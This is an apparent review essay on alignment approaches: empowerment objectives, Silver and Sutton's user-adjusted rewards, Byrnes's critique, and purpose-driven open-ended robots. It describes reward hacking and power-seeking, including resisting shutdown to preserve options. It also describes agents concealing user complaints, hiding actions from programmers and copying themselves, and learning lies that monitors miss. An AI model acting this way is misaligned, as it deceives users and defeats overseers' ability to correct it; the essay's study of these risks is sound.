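Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, nevertheless argues that an agent needs physical entropy in its hardware to want anything. The argument starts from the claim that life maximises entropy under constraints. The constraints store knowledge, and the energy flowing through them supplies movement. In the simplest example, a fire, people arrange the wood, but the fire spreads by itself once it has caught. Kiefer sees empowerment, causal entropic forces and maximum occupancy as versions of the same idea, and *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) reads them the same way.

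Digital circuits work only because they suppress random fluctuations, so that a 1 remains a 1. In living things, according to Kiefer, small fluctuations combine to produce the decisions of the whole organism. A program drives a simulated agent from outside, whereas a real agent's physical noise *is* its uncertainty about what to believe and do. Kiefer concludes that only machines whose physical noise plays this role could have values, and so share ours.

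Kiefer thinks this also explains reward hacking. A simulated agent can have no reason to do anything except increase its reward, so it should become more inclined to tamper with the reward as it becomes more capable. People, however, can revise even deep drives, for example by changing their habits or meditating.

The formulas only weakly support conclusions about hardware. In the simulations run by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, the mouse still varied its route. Kiefer accepts that such simulations produce behaviour that looks both goal-directed and exploratory. He thinks replacing their calculated random numbers with physical noise would be only a first step, because noise is present throughout a living thing. But if two machines make the same choices with the same probabilities, no test of their behaviour could show that only one of them has real motives.

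Physical noise doesn't prevent reward hacking either. Kiefer mentions people who use drugs to stimulate the brain's pleasure centres, and calls this pathological in humans but unavoidable in a pure reward-maximiser. Noise may make an agent depart from its reward, but it doesn't steer the agent toward what its designers intended. Digital networks may also avoid the problem without noise, if Turner is right that training doesn't usually make them pursue reward.

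On revising one's drives, Kiefer objects that a simulated agent can never change the lowest level of its program, which acts as a law of its universe. But people can change their goals even though they can't change the laws of physics that govern their neurons. A digital network can likewise acquire new goals while the code that trains it stays the same.

Kiefer admits that plankton count as deeply aligned with people on this account. Agreement about particular values also depends on things like culture and learning, so a designer who built the right hardware would still have to work out how to convey a purpose to it. A digital system that wanted nothing in Kiefer's sense could still ruin Wiener's factory owner.

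### From a natural tendency to a goal

Even if living things do maximise entropy, it doesn't follow that machines should. A robot that catalogues a library and a robot that burns it down both increase the total entropy of the universe, as the second law of thermodynamics requires. The law describes what both robots do, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them. If maximising entropy were the goal, burning the library would be the better choice, because it produces more entropy.

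Kiefer tries to connect entropy with value through an argument by the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore held that however fully we describe a situation, we can still ask whether it is good. Entropy measures what a description leaves open, so Kiefer suggests that entropy could be the source of value. But Moore's argument applies to entropy too, because we can know that a fire increases entropy and still ask whether the fire is good. Kiefer also acknowledges that specific values are constraints. If so, an instruction to protect the books is a constraint that somebody has to write.

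A more modest inference is reasonable: animals that vary their behaviour may cope better when their surroundings change, so a machine that seeks variety might too. Engineers could test this by blocking one of the mouse's routes. This inference treats nature as a source of designs, and people still have to decide what the machine should cope with and what counts as success.

### Keeping options open as a form of power

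An agent that values its own options may resist control. A switched-off machine has only one future, so its empowerment is $\log_2 1$, or zero. The agent therefore has a reason to protect its power supply and to keep the keys to any door that others might lock.

In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved that optimal agents tend to seek power under a wide range of objectives. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) cites this result as a reason to measure power. An agent that wants to make bottles seeks power as a means to that goal, whereas an empowerment agent has power as its goal.

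Yusuke Hayashi and Koichi Takahashi argued in 2025 that a universal AI would seek control both for its own sake and for the reward that control brings. They studied a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions, and interpreted one term in its formula as a kind of empowerment. If they are right, AIXI's designers have more reason to worry, but the argument depends on how to read a formula for an ideal agent, and doesn't show that trained systems have the same drive.

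### Empowering a person

A designer could instead make a machine maximise a *person's* empowerment. The machine would then have a reason to move obstacles out of the person's way, and wouldn't need to guess where they were going. In Du and colleagues' version, the machine receives

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

where the first term covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and $c$ sets the weight of the person's empowerment.

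The first test used a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person, and an assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. With the person boxed in at the centre, the empowering assistant succeeded every time. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from among all the squares succeeded only half the time, because it sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues. But when the assistant knew the goal was one of only two possibilities, inference always succeeded and took 2.6 steps on average, against 4.8 for the empowering assistant.

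Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a software copilot that couldn't see the landing site. True empowerment took too long to calculate, so the copilot instead used the spread of places the craft might reach in ten random continuations. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one that lacked the empowerment term. When the researchers made $c$ too large, the copilot overrode pilots who wanted to land and hovered, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground.

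*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to larger problems. It uses *effective* empowerment, which measures how much a person's actual choices affect the future, rather than the most they could affect it. One learned model predicts future states from the person's action, another predicts them without it, and the assistant earns reward for the difference. In a cooking game with a simulated human partner, the assistant scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 69 for random actions, 39 for an assistant that inferred rewards, and 5 for Du and colleagues' method.

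Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough period, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward for the person. But the proof assumes the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world, and real people care about far fewer things. The paper gives the example of a family that has a child and so has fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that protected the family's options might discourage them from having the child.

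Language models can use the same objective. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that more than doubled the rate of correct first attempts compared with the strongest alternative. Programmers also preferred it to another assistant. These results are encouraging, but helping someone write code rarely involves choices like whether to have a child.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how badly the original objective can fail. Suppose a person has three steps to achieve any one of four goals. One interface blocks all four goals but lets the person flip any of seven unrelated switches. Each step offers eight choices, including doing nothing, so the person's empowerment is $3 \log_2 8$, or 9 bits. A second interface freezes the switches and lets the person achieve whichever goal they like. They can achieve one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or achieve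 none, so there are 13 possible histories and their empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or about 3.70 bits. A machine that maximises empowerment would choose the first interface and leave the person unable to achieve any of the goals.

Effective empowerment avoids this problem if the person ignores the useless switches, but it can't detect crossed controls. Suppose there are two goals, and an interface delivers the one the person is pursuing 90 per cent of the time and neither the rest of the time. If the connections are swapped so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, the person's behaviour still has 0.9 bits of influence on the world, but their chance of success falls from 90 per cent to zero.

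Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's alternative measures how likely the person would be to achieve each goal on a list if they tried. This measure rules out both the switches and the crossed controls. But somebody has to write the list of goals, which empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a machine can game the choice of list, and they don't recommend any of these measures as a safe objective by itself.

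Helping one person can also take options away from others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in hundreds of small simulated grids. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of the grids, depending on what the assistants could do. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner, because freeing them wouldn't help the user.

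Assistants that inferred the user's goal did this in 49 to 61 per cent of grids, and in 96 per cent when they could also freeze the bystander in place. The researchers suspect these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowering assistants had less reason to freeze the bystander because they already expected random movement.

Yang and colleagues then told the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In the grids where it had previously harmed the bystander, it now increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user achieved fewer of their own goals. The researchers had given the two people equal weight, and acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. Myers and colleagues point out that changing a sign in the formula would make the assistant minimise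 someone's empowerment, which a government could use against its opponents.

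## Agents whose reward function is adjusted to the user

David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that the user state a goal in plain words, which the system turns into a reward function and corrects from the user's reactions as it learns. This is closer to ordinary instruction than protecting the user's options, which doesn't require the assistant to find out what the user wants.

### Rewards from measured events

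Silver and Sutton begin *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) by criticizing how developers train language models. Typically an expert judges a model's answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. They think it limits what a model can learn, because the model gets no credit for a strategy that its judges underrate.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" favors *grounded* rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted. An expert who rates a cake recipe just by reading it is prejudging it, whereas someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. An agent that teaches a language could be rewarded based on exam results, and one that develops materials based on the measured strength of a new alloy.

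No single signal would suit every user, so the reward function would be a neural network that takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs a single number. If a user typed "improve my fitness", the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would then be fine-tuned using the user's satisfaction as feedback.

Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels. They give no formula, but one way to write it is

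$$\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\left[U \mid \pi_w\right] \qquad \text{where} \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r_w(x_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the measured signals at step $t$, $w$ for the adjustable settings of the reward function, and $U$ for the user's feedback. At the inner level, on the right, the agent learns the policy that earns the most reward under the current settings. At the outer level, the system looks for settings whose policy pleases the user.

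A wearable tracker produces data all day, while a user may give a rating once a week. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human data will therefore let the agent learn a great deal on its own. Their precedent is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more. However, no tracker can establish whether its wearer is fit in the way that a proof checker can establish whether a proof is correct.

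### One correction to a fitness plan

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of three signals: how many beats per minute the user's resting heart rate is below 70, hours of sleep, and thousands of steps a day. All the weights start at 1. The agent can recommend any of three plans.

| Plan | Beats below 70 | Hours of sleep | Thousands of steps | Reward, all weights 1 | Reward, sleep weight 4 | Reward, steps weight 0.1 |
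|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks at dawn | 6 | 6 | 16 | 28 | 46 | 13.6 |
| Evening walks | 5 | 8 | 10 | 23 | 47 | 14 |
| Long lie-ins | 1 | 11 | 3 | 15 | 48 | 12.3 |

The agent recommends the dawn walks, and after a week the exhausted user rates the plan 2 out of 10. The outer level has to change the weights, but the rating doesn't determine how. If it reduces the weight on steps to 0.1, the agent switches to evening walks. If it raises the weight on sleep to 4, the agent recommends eleven hours in bed, and the user will complain again. Raising the sleep weight leads to evening walks only if the new weight is between 3.5 and about 3.67.

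A remark such as "I'm not getting enough sleep" would help more than a numerical rating, and the proposed network could use it because it takes conversation as input. But the user can only correct problems they notice, so they would give good ratings for years to a plan that felt pleasant but slowly damaged their knees.

### The optimal reward problem

The idea of choosing an agent's reward to serve some other objective is older than this proposal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took it from evolution, which scores animals by reproduction but gives them rewards for eating and playing. Let $F$ be a fitness function that scores an agent's whole life history $h$, and let $\mathcal{E}$ be a range of environments. The optimal reward function is

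$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{E}}\left[F(h)\right]$$

where $h$ is the history that results when the agent learns in environment $E$ using reward $r$. Researchers call the search for $r^*$ the optimal reward problem, which is also the title of Sorg's thesis (2011).

In one of the 2009 experiments, an agent lived in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't itself raise fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one penalised being hungry and thirsty by 0.05, and being hungry but not thirsty by 0.01. So it penalised thirst, which wasn't part of the fitness function. With a much larger penalty for thirst, the agent drank so much that it had too little time to eat.

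A second experiment put food in closed boxes, but only during the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes from the start, even though they were empty, so the agent already knew how to open them when the food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to learn to open boxes after that.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that the reason to give an agent a reward that differs from the designer's own objective is that the agent has limits. They simulated a bird that searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. Whenever it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

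In one version the bird could plan far ahead but couldn't see the worm until it reached it. When the researchers rewarded it only for eating, it found about one worm in every 116,000 steps, which was far worse than moving at random. They then searched for the best reward of the form

$$r = \beta_E\, e + \beta_c \left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $e$ is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the second term. An action that the bird hadn't taken for ten steps therefore earned 0.89, about six times as much as a worm. With this reward the bird ate a worm every 13 steps or so. An ideal agent that remembered where it had looked needed about 9.

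In another version the bird could see the worm but could plan only a few moves ahead. A bonus for neglected actions again helped, sometimes as much as planning two more moves ahead would have. Once the bird could plan eight moves ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, the designer's own objective worked best without the bonus.

These experiments support part of Silver and Sutton's plan. An agent's reward needn't resemble the purpose it serves, and a limited agent may do far better if it doesn't. However, the researchers could run thousands of simulated lives, while a user can try only one fitness plan at a time. Later methods need less trial and error. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) cites work by Zheng, Oh and Singh that adjusts the reward gradually by following a gradient. A more serious difference is that an agent can influence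 a user's rating without helping the user, whereas the bird could change the count of worms only by eating them.

### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably come from agents that learn by experience. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that their plan for the reward would make such an agent callously indifferent to its users.

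An agent rewarded according to measured signals can raise the user's step count by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker, increase their hours of sleep by drugging them, and improve their Spanish exam result by bribing the examiner. If the agent is powerful enough, it can also force the user to exercise.

Silver and Sutton would expect the user to object and the reward function to change in response. They apply this to the thought experiment about a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, and suggest that signs of human concern could change the machine's reward before it did so. Silver made the same point on a DeepMind podcast, although he said he didn't claim to have the answers and that the problem needed an enormous amount of research.

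Byrnes replies that feedback is one more signal for the agent to raise. The agent could pressure people into giving good ratings, or alter them so that they show more signs of happiness. He doesn't think the second level helps. As he understands the plan, a small learning system would choose weights for perhaps 100 signals, and if every choice of weights is dangerous, choosing skilfully makes no difference.

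The form of the danger depends on how engineers build the two levels. Silver and Sutton mention in a footnote that one could treat the user's feedback as the agent's single overall reward. An agent built that way would gain directly from turning a rating of 2 into an 8, by whatever means. An agent that works only for the measured signals has no reason to want a good rating for its own sake. But if it judges the future by its current weights, it has a reason to stop the user's feedback from correcting them. In the fitness example, the dawn walks are worth 28 a day to the agent and the evening walks 23, so it gains 5 a day by concealing the user's complaint.

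A weak agent couldn't do much about this, and the complaint would get through. So the objection depends on what happens as agents become more capable. At present, engineers train an agent, switch it off if they don't like what it does, and change the reward, as they would with the boat that circled in the harbour. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and making money, for quite a while. But a good planner prepares for obstacles, as people pack a lunch if they think the cafeteria may be closed. An agent that expects its programmers to change it can prepare for that too, by hiding what it is doing. Some actions also can't be undone, so correcting an agent comes too late if it has already copied itself to computers elsewhere.

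Feedback can teach concealment even when nobody planned for it. Suppose a lie earns an agent 5 if the user believes it and costs 20 if the user finds out. When users catch half of all lies, the average lie loses 7.5. When they catch one in ten, it gains

$$0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 20 = 2.5$$

The designer meant to penalize lying, but the reward function penalizes only detected lies. An agent that gets better at hiding its lies will learn that lying increases its reward.

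The last part of the criticism is goal misgeneralisation, which can arise because an agent chooses plans by its learned values rather than by the reward itself. Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, because they don't want to become addicted. Some opioid users take naltrexone, which changes what their brains find rewarding. That is admirable in a person, but a programmer would see the same behaviour in an AI as the agent rewriting its reward function.

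A mismatch between the reward and the learned values might sometimes help the user. An agent that had learned to care about real walks might refuse to shake the tracker, even though shaking it would increase its reward. Byrnes accepts that errors in the reward and errors in the learned values could in theory cancel out, but sees no reason to expect that they will.

He also warns against being reassured by today's language models, which he thinks are mostly as kind as they seem because they learned by imitating human writing. An agent that learns from its own experience doesn't acquire kindness this way. If it watches people queue for ice cream, it learns how to get ice cream, but this gives it no reason to care about waiting its turn.

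Byrnes reasons from how these algorithms work and offers no experiment on an agent with a user-adjusted reward. His argument shows that Silver and Sutton haven't explained how to keep the feedback honest, but it doesn't justify his near-certainty that any such agent that seemed nice would be pretending.

### The discussion of Byrnes's post

One commenter thought that reward hacking might hold back the agents themselves. AlphaZero became superhuman at games where cheating was practically impossible. An AI rewarded for research papers that merely looked good would produce bad papers, and progress would stop until someone solved the problem.

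Byrnes answered that a company could give its customers a reward button and tell them to wait before pressing it. People can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one, and they can check that the money an agent earned is in the bank. The button would produce useful and profitable agents until one could seize it. He admitted that it wouldn't work for research on AI safety, because experts have disagreed for years about which arguments in that field are sound. An agent could therefore earn its reward with a persuasive but mistaken argument. The commenter replied that checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one.

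Another objection was that an agent can't yet coerce anyone while it is forming its values, so it has no chance to learn that coercion brings reward. The commenter thought the agent would more likely learn some complicated stand-in for the reward and behave strangely in situations far from its training. Byrnes pointed out that a chess program may learn early that losing its queen is bad and still discover queen sacrifices later. An agent that keeps learning will also correct most of its mistaken values, since acting on them brings disappointing rewards. The exceptions are irreversible actions and things the agent deliberately never tries.

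The commenter was rightly dissatisfied. Rewards can correct an agent only where somebody can judge the result, and people may be unable to judge the plans of a system much cleverer than they are. By the end of the exchange, both agreed that no reward function could reliably evaluate an agent's behaviour all the way to superintelligence.

A third reader suggested that someone sympathetic to Silver might reply that the plan is incomplete, but engineers will have time to improve it before any agent can do catastrophic damage. Byrnes answered that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution. The disagreement is largely about how much warning there would be, and neither side has evidence about that.

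### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes has since tried to describe a better reward function. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Almost every reward function in the field fits this description, and he expects all behaviorist ones to fail in the same way as the penalty for lying.

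Setting traps for the agent wouldn't solve this, in his view. A prisoner whom the guards repeatedly catch and punish learns which escape routes don't work, but he will still leave if a riot opens the gates. Likewise, an agent that falls for a trap can learn to recognise traps while still wanting to break the rules.

Byrnes also considers a suggestion by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, that the reward function should get smarter along with the agent. This resembles Silver and Sutton's adaptive reward, except that other AI systems might help with the monitoring. Byrnes concedes that these assistants could keep an agent from becoming very deceptive. In the example above, if they caught more than one lie in five, lying would reduce the agent's reward on average. But he argues that the assistants will miss some lies, and that an agent that learns to predict which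 ones they miss will tell only those.

The alternative is a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking. A reward for curiosity already does this, although Byrnes thinks curiosity makes agents harder to align. The human social instincts that he hopes to copy are a more promising example, and *Reward Function Design* (2025) describes how they might differ from ordinary rewards. A person who sees a large spider keeps away from it instead of just closing their eyes, because the thought of a spider nearby is unpleasant too. Similarly, a person can feel bad about a friend who is suffering far away, and an agent with a reward like that would gain nothing by looking elsewhere.

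The same post discusses when to stop adjusting an agent's desires. Too much adjustment makes them fit every loophole in the reward function, while too little leaves them as crude as they were at the start, and the agent has to extend them to new situations without help. Byrnes has no solution. The trade-off also affects Silver and Sutton's plan, because they want the agent to keep learning throughout its life.

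*We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning may spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be. One commenter thought that language model researchers also neglect this question, since they mostly study the effects of the few reward schemes in use and seldom compare alternatives.

### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that Junhyuk Oh, one of the researchers who developed the gradient method for learning rewards, would lead the company's work on reinforcement learning.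 The company confirmed the appointment. Sutton is working on agents that learn from experience at Oak Lab.

Silver and Sutton have taken different public positions on the risks of AI. Silver has said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sutton asked in a talk why people already feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes replied that Sutton predicts the abilities of future agents in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, so the agents' motives should be open to prediction too.

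That chapter sets out Silver and Sutton's joint view of safety. They acknowledge that people will have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that agents which stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to understand. They don't promise perfect alignment, but they argue that an agent which keeps learning can adapt when a pandemic or a broken machine changes its surroundings, and can detect when it is upsetting people. They also expect the physical world to slow things down, since even an AI-designed drug needs trials that can't be done overnight. But this delay applies only where the reward depends on slow events. An agent that writes software or proves theorems can get its results in seconds, and its users may need much longer to decide whether they are happy with them.

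## Robots that invent goals within a human purpose

An open-ended learning robot starts learning before anyone gives it a task, whereas Silver and Sutton's agent starts from a user's request. The robot explores a room, sets itself goals such as lifting a cup or opening a drawer, and practises them. Later, people give it tasks that it didn't know about while it was practising.

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, counted more than 200 machine-learning papers from 2022 that used the term "open-ended learning", and complained that very few papers define it. They define a process as open-ended if it occasionally produces things that an observer considers new, and never stops doing so. In a robot, these things can be goals. The robot then needs a goal-conditioned policy, which chooses each action based on both the situation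 and the current goal, so that one network can learn both to lift cups and to open drawers.

A goal that looks new to an observer may be no use to anybody. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, therefore judge a robot by how well it does on later tasks. Its practice should lead it to the settings

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{g \sim \tau(g)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi(a \mid s, g, \theta)}\, R(g)\right]$$

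Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable settings of the robot's controller, $g$ for a goal drawn from the distribution $\tau$ of all possible goals in that environment, and $R(g)$ for the total reward that measures performance on that goal. The robot can't calculate this score while it practises, because it doesn't yet know the test goals. Intrinsic motivation gives it a signal to guide its practice instead.

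### Kinds of intrinsic motivation

Baldassarre and colleagues list three kinds of motivation signal. A novelty signal rewards observations that differ from those in the robot's memory, a surprise signal rewards prediction errors, and a competence signal rewards improvement at a goal. *tinyDSM* (2026), which describes a learning system for very small robots, groups novelty and surprise as knowledge-based motivation and contrasts them with competence.

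Rewarding surprise and rewarding gains in competence have different effects when part of the world is unpredictable. A robot that seeks surprise could watch television static forever, because it will never learn to predict the next speck. A competence signal would soon fall to zero, since the robot gets no better at producing a chosen pattern of specks. Suppose the signal is the rise in the robot's success rate over the past week. If the robot has gone from 20 to 50 per cent at opening drawers and from 95 to 96 per cent at pushing a cube, but still can't thread a needle, the signal is 0.3 for drawers, 0.01 for cubes and zero for needles. The robot will therefore practise opening drawers and give up on needles, even if another month of practice would have brought success.

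Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that every such signal has characteristic failures, but that some signals may compensate for others' weaknesses. For example, an agent that seeks empowerment can settle in a small area where it has many states to switch between. Belikov proposes an experiment to test whether a limited supply of energy would force agents out of such habits. The robots in *tinyDSM* combine signals by multiplying scores for novelty, progress and difficulty, so they do not practice a skill that scores zero on any of them.

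Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, built a robot system that combines novelty with difficulty. A language model looks at the scene and suggests tasks. Other models write programs to carry them out, check the results, and save the successful parts in a library of skills. The system chooses the task with the highest value of

$$\text{average of } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}} \;\times\; 4\bar r(1-\bar r)$$

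where $n$ is the number of times it has tried a certain skill with a certain object, and $\bar r$ is a cautious estimate of how often the necessary skills succeed. Lifting a cup, after 8 attempts and with skills that succeed 90 per cent of the time, scores $0.33 \times 0.36$, or 0.12. Pouring from an untouched jug, with skills that succeed 5 per cent of the time, scores $1 \times 0.19$. Opening a drawer, after 3 attempts and with skills that succeed half the time, scores $0.5 \times 1$ and wins.

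After 50 rounds of this play, a standard coding agent using the skill library succeeded 32.3 per cent of the time on new tasks in the same simulator, compared with 23.2 per cent without play and 24.7 per cent after play with randomly chosen tasks. So most of the gain came from the choice of what to practise. Better planning and checking during the test helped even more, raising success to 36.3 per cent without play and 44.3 per cent with it. Some of the skills also carried over to a real robot arm, which succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts with the library and 24 without it.

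The formula does not depend on whether anyone wants the drawer open. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that designers of intrinsically motivated systems still define progress through an engineered signal. Zhang and colleagues did not need to include a user's purpose in their signal, because the robot mostly practised in the kinds of scene where they would test it.

### Learning more than anyone needs

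A home offers far more to learn than a laboratory table. Suppose a robot has 1,000 hours to practise in a house where it could learn 100 skills, each of which takes 50 hours to master. If the robot divides its time evenly, it spends 10 hours on each skill and masters none. If its owner needs only ten of the skills, the robot could have mastered those ten in 500 hours.

The robot may also practise things its owner would forbid. Baldassarre and colleagues give the examples of searching a personal bag, breaking fragile objects and entering a private room. Any of these could get a high novelty score.

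Their remedy is to give the robot a purpose before it starts exploring. In the formula, a purpose narrows the distribution $\tau$ from everything that could happen in the house to what someone might ask for. The robot still chooses its own goals within that range. The European Union's PILLAR-Robots project funded this research. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project aims to increase robots' autonomy while leading them to acquire knowledge that real applications need.

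### The purpose framework

In the framework, a human purpose is general, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The robot has an internal version of each purpose. A version that a designer builds in, such as a charged battery, is a *need*, and one that the robot learns from a user is a *mission*.

Needs and missions don't specify particular places, so the robot has to work out what they mean wherever it is. Sorted fruit might mean bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case in one kitchen, but apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another. These arrangements are goals. A robot can also create a mission for itself to serve another mission. For example, it might learn to open doors so that it can reach the people it has to visit.

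Baldassarre and colleagues define success as *triangular alignment*, where the three corners of the triangle are the person, the robot and the world. Let $s$ be a state of the world, let $h(s)$ be how the person perceives and interprets it, and let $c(s)$ be how the robot does. If $P_h$ contains the situations that satisfy the person's purpose and $P_c$ those that satisfy the robot's mission, then the two are aligned when

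$$\{s : h(s) \in P_h\} = \{s : c(s) \in P_c\}$$

Triangular alignment requires that the same states of the world satisfy both the person and the robot, even if they use different concepts and perceive the world differently. Suppose the user keeps tomatoes with the vegetables, but the robot classes them as fruit. In a kitchen without tomatoes, the same arrangements satisfy both, so no test there will reveal the difference. The CoinRun agent had the same problem when every coin was at the right-hand end of the level. Triangular alignment clearly defines what the designer wants, but checking it in one kitchen doesn't establish that it holds in another.

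The framework divides the designer's work into four sub-problems. Two of them are *arbitration*, which is deciding between competing purposes, and *human-robot alignment*, which is getting the right purposes into the robot. A designer can hardwire purposes, a user can state them in words, or the robot can infer them from examples of results the user liked. But the designer may hardwire the wrong purpose, words are ambiguous, and a few examples may not show what they have in common.

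*Grounding* is finding the goals that would satisfy a purpose in a particular place, for instance by recognising which objects are fruit and which are containers. *Competence acquisition* is learning to achieve those goals. The robot can do this with ordinary reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise.

How much competence the robot needs depends on the purpose. Sometimes one good result is enough, but sometimes the user wants the robot to be ready for any task of a certain type. Suppose a robot can put toys into four boxes with success rates of 100, 90, 50 and 0 per cent. If the user just wants the toys off the floor, the robot can always use the first box and has nothing more to learn. If the user will name a box later, the relevant score is the average, 60 per cent, and the robot should keep practising with the last two boxes. Open-ended learning is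 most useful for this second kind of purpose.

### A battery and a visitor

To illustrate arbitration, Baldassarre and colleagues describe a robot with two purposes. It has a built-in need to keep its battery charged, much like an animal's hunger, and its user has given it a mission to visit people during the day. The robot scores a situation by adding up the utility of each purpose, weighted by its priority:

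$$U = \pi_{\text{visit}}\, u_{\text{visit}} + \pi_{\text{charge}}\, u_{\text{charge}}$$

The example consists of eight hypothetical trials. At first the robot's priority for visiting people is 10 and its priority for charging is 2. During the day it visits people and neglects its battery. At night visiting has no value, so the robot goes to the charger, but on one occasion it passes a sleeping person on the way. The user then lowers the visiting priority to 5 and gives night visits a negative utility. In the remaining trials the robot visits people by day, keeps away from them at night, and recharges when its battery is low.

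The new priorities alone needn't produce this improvement. Suppose both utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the robot can't visit and charge at once. A full visit is worth 10 under the old priorities and 5 under the new ones, while charging is worth at most 2 under either. The robot will therefore keep visiting until its battery is flat. The designer has to specify something else, and the choice affects what the robot does:

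| What the designer specifies | With priorities 10 and 2 | With priorities 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both utilities lie between 0 and 1 | Never charges | Never charges |
| The utility of charging rises to 4 as the battery empties | Never charges | Charges below 37.5 per cent |
| The robot chooses at random, favouring higher scores | Charges 0.03 per cent of the time | Charges 4.7 per cent of the time |
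| A low battery always comes first | Charges | Charges |
| The robot adds up utility over the next nine hours | Charges | Charges |

In the second row, the utility of charging is $4(1-b)$, where $b$ is the fraction of charge left. Charging is then worth $8(1-b)$, which exceeds 5 when $b$ is below 0.375 but never exceeds 10. This formula is the simplest way to produce the behaviour in the imagined trials.

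The third row uses a rule that Baldassarre and colleagues suggest for conflicting purposes. The robot picks each purpose with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \pi u}$, where a higher $\beta$ makes it follow the scores more strictly. The figures are for $\beta = 1$ and utilities of 1. The new priorities make charging more likely, but the robot still ignores an empty battery 95 per cent of the time, which is bad design. The fourth row uses a strict hierarchy, which they also suggest, in which some purposes always come first.

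The last row requires no change to the priorities. Suppose the battery will last three more hours, and an hour of charging would provide eight hours of visits. Under the old priorities, visiting until the battery runs out earns 30, while charging first earns 2 for charging and then 80 for the visits. A robot that looks far enough ahead would therefore charge first because it values visits. So the original fault may have been planning too short a time ahead rather than having the wrong priorities.

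Baldassarre and colleagues advise designers to settle conflicts by changing priorities, because changing individual utilities could distort comparisons within a purpose. This advice is sensible, but doubling all of a purpose's utilities has the same effect as doubling its priority, so a priority of 5 means little until the designer has fixed the scale of the utilities.

The night-time rule also depends on the scale. Suppose the only charger is beside a bed, and being near a sleeping person has a utility of −1, which becomes −5 when multiplied by the priority of 5. If charging is worth at most 2, the robot stays away all night and its battery may run flat. If charging is worth up to 8, as in the second row, the robot will disturb the sleeper once its battery falls below 37.5 per cent. The change that solved the daytime problem has therefore weakened the night-time rule, because a large enough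 gain outweighs a penalty in a weighted sum.

### Learning to manipulate blue objects

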